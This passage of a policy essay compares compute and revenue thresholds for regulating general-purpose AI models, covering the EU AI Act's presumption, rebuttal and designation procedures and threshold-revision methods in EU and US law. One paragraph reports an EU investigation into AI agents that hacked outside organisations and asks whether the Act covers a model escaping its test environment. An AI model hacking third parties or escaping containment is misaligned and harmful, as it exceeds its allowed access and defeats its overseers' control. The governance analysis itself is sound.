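A presumption determines who has to prove whether a model is risky. A model above the threshold counts as risky unless its developer shows otherwise, and a model below it is exempt unless an authority shows that it is risky. When the evidence is unclear, the model keeps the status it got from the threshold.

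### Four models under five rules

The first three of these invented models are dangerous, and the fourth is harmless.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient frontier model from a young company | 8 × 10²⁵ | $300 million |
| Distilled model that anyone can download | 4 × 10²⁴ | $20 million |
| Unreleased model that only its developer uses | 2 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion |
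| Mediocre model from a mid-sized firm | 3 × 10²⁵ | $200 million |

The next table assumes that the tests work and that the first four rules cover internal use.

| Rule | Efficient | Distilled | Unreleased | Mediocre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁶ | Missed | Missed | Covered | Exempt |
| Compute above 10²⁵ and revenue above $500 million | Missed | Missed | Covered | Exempt |
| Compute above 10²⁵ or revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered |
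| Compute above 10²⁵, then tests | Covered | Never tested | Covered | Cleared |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Missed unless designated | Disputed | Covered unless rebutted |

The "and" rule does no better than a compute threshold of 10²⁶ alone, although its own compute threshold is ten times lower. It misses the efficient model because the developer doesn't earn enough yet.

The "or" rule covers the efficient model but also the mediocre one. Its revenue test makes no difference here, because the only developer with high revenue is already above the compute threshold. In a larger group, the test would add every model from a big company, including weak ones.

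Using a compute filter to choose which models to test works best of the first four rules, but it still misses the distilled model. A filter at 10²⁴ FLOP would catch that model, but many more harmless ones would also have to be tested. Lawmakers could instead cover any model that fails a dangerous-capability test, whatever its compute, but someone would first have to pick out the distilled model from thousands of other small ones, a job the EU gives to the Commission.

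### Presumption and rebuttal in the AI Act

As of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the conditions for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's compute before a large pre-training run starts, so a notification may arrive months before there is a finished model to test.

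The developer can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer may try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it generally can't rely on safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that could help someone make a weapon poses a systemic risk even if a filter blocks such requests.

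Test results are the best evidence for a rebuttal, but the developer may not have them when it notifies the Commission. The Commission can therefore consider later evidence and set conditions for looking at the case again. The duties apply until the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer, so the mid-sized firm in the example might have to meet the full duties for months.

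Rebuttal also has the main weakness of a relative threshold. It compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model of fixed ability becomes easier to exempt as the frontier advances. In 2028, a developer might win an exemption for a model with all the abilities that made a 2026 model dangerous.

A model's compute total can keep growing after release, because the European Commission treats every version that a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as one model. A model released at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could cross the threshold a year later through more reinforcement learning. But the same approach can also delay the duties, because models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and a new release built from an old pre-training run can get the same extra time.

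The unreleased model is the hardest to classify because the Act is unclear about internal use. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, because if it doesn't, the model's training compute is irrelevant.

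### Finding dangerous models below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII assigns no weights to its seven criteria, so a developer can't calculate the outcome in advance. A developer whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

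According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of AI developers. A simple majority can issue an alert, which must give the relevant facts and explain the concern. If a third of the members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the Commission's AI Office may refuse.

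In July 2025 the legal news service MLex reported that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations during the first year of the rules, before it had full enforcement powers. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, ten months after developers' duties began.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission's pages on the procedure and on enforcement don't name any designated models. The Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the AI Office has received information from developers and held technical talks with them. It calls such talks the "first tool of choice".

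The Commission may also struggle to learn which small models are dangerous. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. If the distilled model in the example helped someone carry out an attack, these rules wouldn't require its developer to tell the AI Office, and the Commission would lack the evidence it most needed to designate the model.

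The Commission's powers to investigate have grown. Under rules that took effect in August, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it can demand access to a model's weights and source code, and can make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel as testers without a separate selection process.

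A downloadable model is easier still, because the Commission can test its own copy without asking anyone, though designation can't recall other people's copies.

Staff time may be the tightest limit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. If a thorough evaluation took four people one month, the unit could complete nine a month if it did no other work. A team this small can evaluate a few suspicious models this way, but not every model below the threshold.

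### Why the EU threshold hasn't moved

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without repeating the full legislative process. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires it to do so when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

The same power covers benchmarks and other indicators. In answers published in 2025, the European Commission said it could adjust the compute threshold, add other thresholds, or do both. It might therefore be able to adopt an "or" rule without a new law, presuming systemic risk in any model that either took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or scored high enough on a benchmark.

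The Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), brought together experts from around the world between September 2024 and June 2025. They wrote six reports advising the Commission, including one on compute thresholds and another on how to categorise general-purpose models.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut it. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

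By February 2026, an internal Commission note had listed the threshold review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Enforcement procedures came first, and the Commission adopted them in July. The note gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although better criteria would help with designations.

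In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, though observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July. The Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

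The delay probably has two causes. The Commission needed working enforcement procedures before August 2026, whatever the threshold was. It also faces opposing arguments about whether to raise or lower the threshold.

### Recommendations, rulemaking and formulas

American laws and bills leave more of the decision to legislatures.

| Method | Example | Who makes the change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
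| Delegated act | EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | No fixed date for a decision |
| Yearly recommendation | California's SB 53, Great American AI Act | The legislature | The legislature can ignore it |
| Agency rulemaking | New York's RAISE Act | A state agency | It may not be able to change a figure in the statute |
| Automatic formula | None of these laws | Nobody, once the formula is law | A wrong guess stays in force |

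Like California's law, the federal draft requires yearly recommendations on whether to update its definitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the head of CAISI would make them, starting by January 2028. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train in January 2027 will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by then. Congress would still have to pass an amendment to change the definitions.

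The draft would also let the Secretary of Commerce write rules, including criteria for when a change to a model is "substantial". These criteria could have a large effect even if the compute threshold stays the same, because developers must publish a new report when they release a substantially modified model. The Forum notes that New York's law grants similar rulemaking authority. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature, but it can replace a threshold written into law only if the law allows it.

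Legislators dropped a clause from SB 53 on dangerous small developers, which would at least have given the attorney general the job of looking for developers that the law missed. The yearly review they kept is mainly about definitions, so it may not prompt anyone to look at particular companies.

A formula would update the threshold without waiting for anyone to revise it. For example, a law could start its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and divide it by three every year to allow for better algorithms. Developers would know the figure years in advance, and lobbyists would have no later revisions to influence.

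But nobody knows the right rate. After three years, this threshold would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms had improved 10× a year, the ability that worried lawmakers would take only 10²³ FLOP, and the threshold would be 37 times too high. If algorithms had improved 1.6× a year, the ability would still take 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the threshold would be more than six times too low.

### Using tests to move a compute threshold

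Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that an international system able to halt large training runs could use tests to replace the guess in such a formula. They don't want test results to decide which runs may go ahead, because tests look for known dangers and may miss unknown ones. A ban on training also has to apply before there is a model to test.

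One proposal is a compute limit that an expert panel would revise regularly, using broad capability tests. If a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model, the panel could lower the limit.

Suppose the first model to reach a certain score took 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later another reaches it with 2.5 × 10²⁵. The compute needed has fallen by a factor of four, so the panel would cut a limit of 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁵. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin, because tests are imprecise. A twofold margin would lower the new limit to 1.25 × 10²⁵.

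This approach keeps the main advantages of compute and needs far fewer tests than a rule based directly on test results. The panel only has to measure a few of the most efficient models well, rather than test every model.

But one unusual model could change the limit greatly. If the distilled model in the earlier example reached the same score with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would fall 25-fold, even though nobody could repeat that result without a stronger model to learn from. The mediocre model, at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be far above the new limit. The panel could leave distilled models out of the calculation, but it would then be setting a limit that it knew would miss some dangerous models.

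The panel would also need accurate compute figures for the most efficient models, and companies usually keep those figures secret. A company that expected its new method to lower everyone's limit would have a reason to overstate the compute it had used.

In a treaty meant to stop dangerous training, a limit that is too low may be acceptable because it misses fewer models. Needless coverage is a more serious problem in an ordinary safety law. The regulator could still use the method, but should wait until several models from different developers have reached the same score with less compute.

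### Speed, notice and lobbying

A threshold that can change quickly is harder to plan for. A company might spend months preparing a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the regulator might then lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ after the run had started. The regulator could promise six months' notice, but algorithms that improve 3× a year become about 1.7 times as efficient in that time. The notice period is safer if the regulator can also designate individual models, because it can then act against an especially dangerous model before the new threshold applies.

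Whoever sets the figure will also face pressure from the companies it affects. Over time, this can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. France and Germany openly linked the EU threshold to the interests of local companies. California legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 fivefold after opponents objected.

In a paper for a think-tank project that Amazon and Microsoft supported, Meyers and colleagues ask the AI Office to reconsider compute thresholds. The companies' interest in the outcome doesn't make the argument wrong, and many researchers without that support also think compute is a poor guide to risk. Even so, the EU takes a sensible precaution by requiring members of its scientific panel to publish their interests and barring them from taking instructions from anyone.

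A legislature is the best body to decide what a threshold is for, because that purpose determines whether the figure should rise or fall. It could then have an agency set the figure once a year, within limits written into the law, after an independent panel publishes its advice. If the agency missed the deadline, the panel's figure would take effect automatically. This would give unelected experts some power, but only within the law's limits, and a review could no longer go on for a year or more without a decision, as the EU's has.
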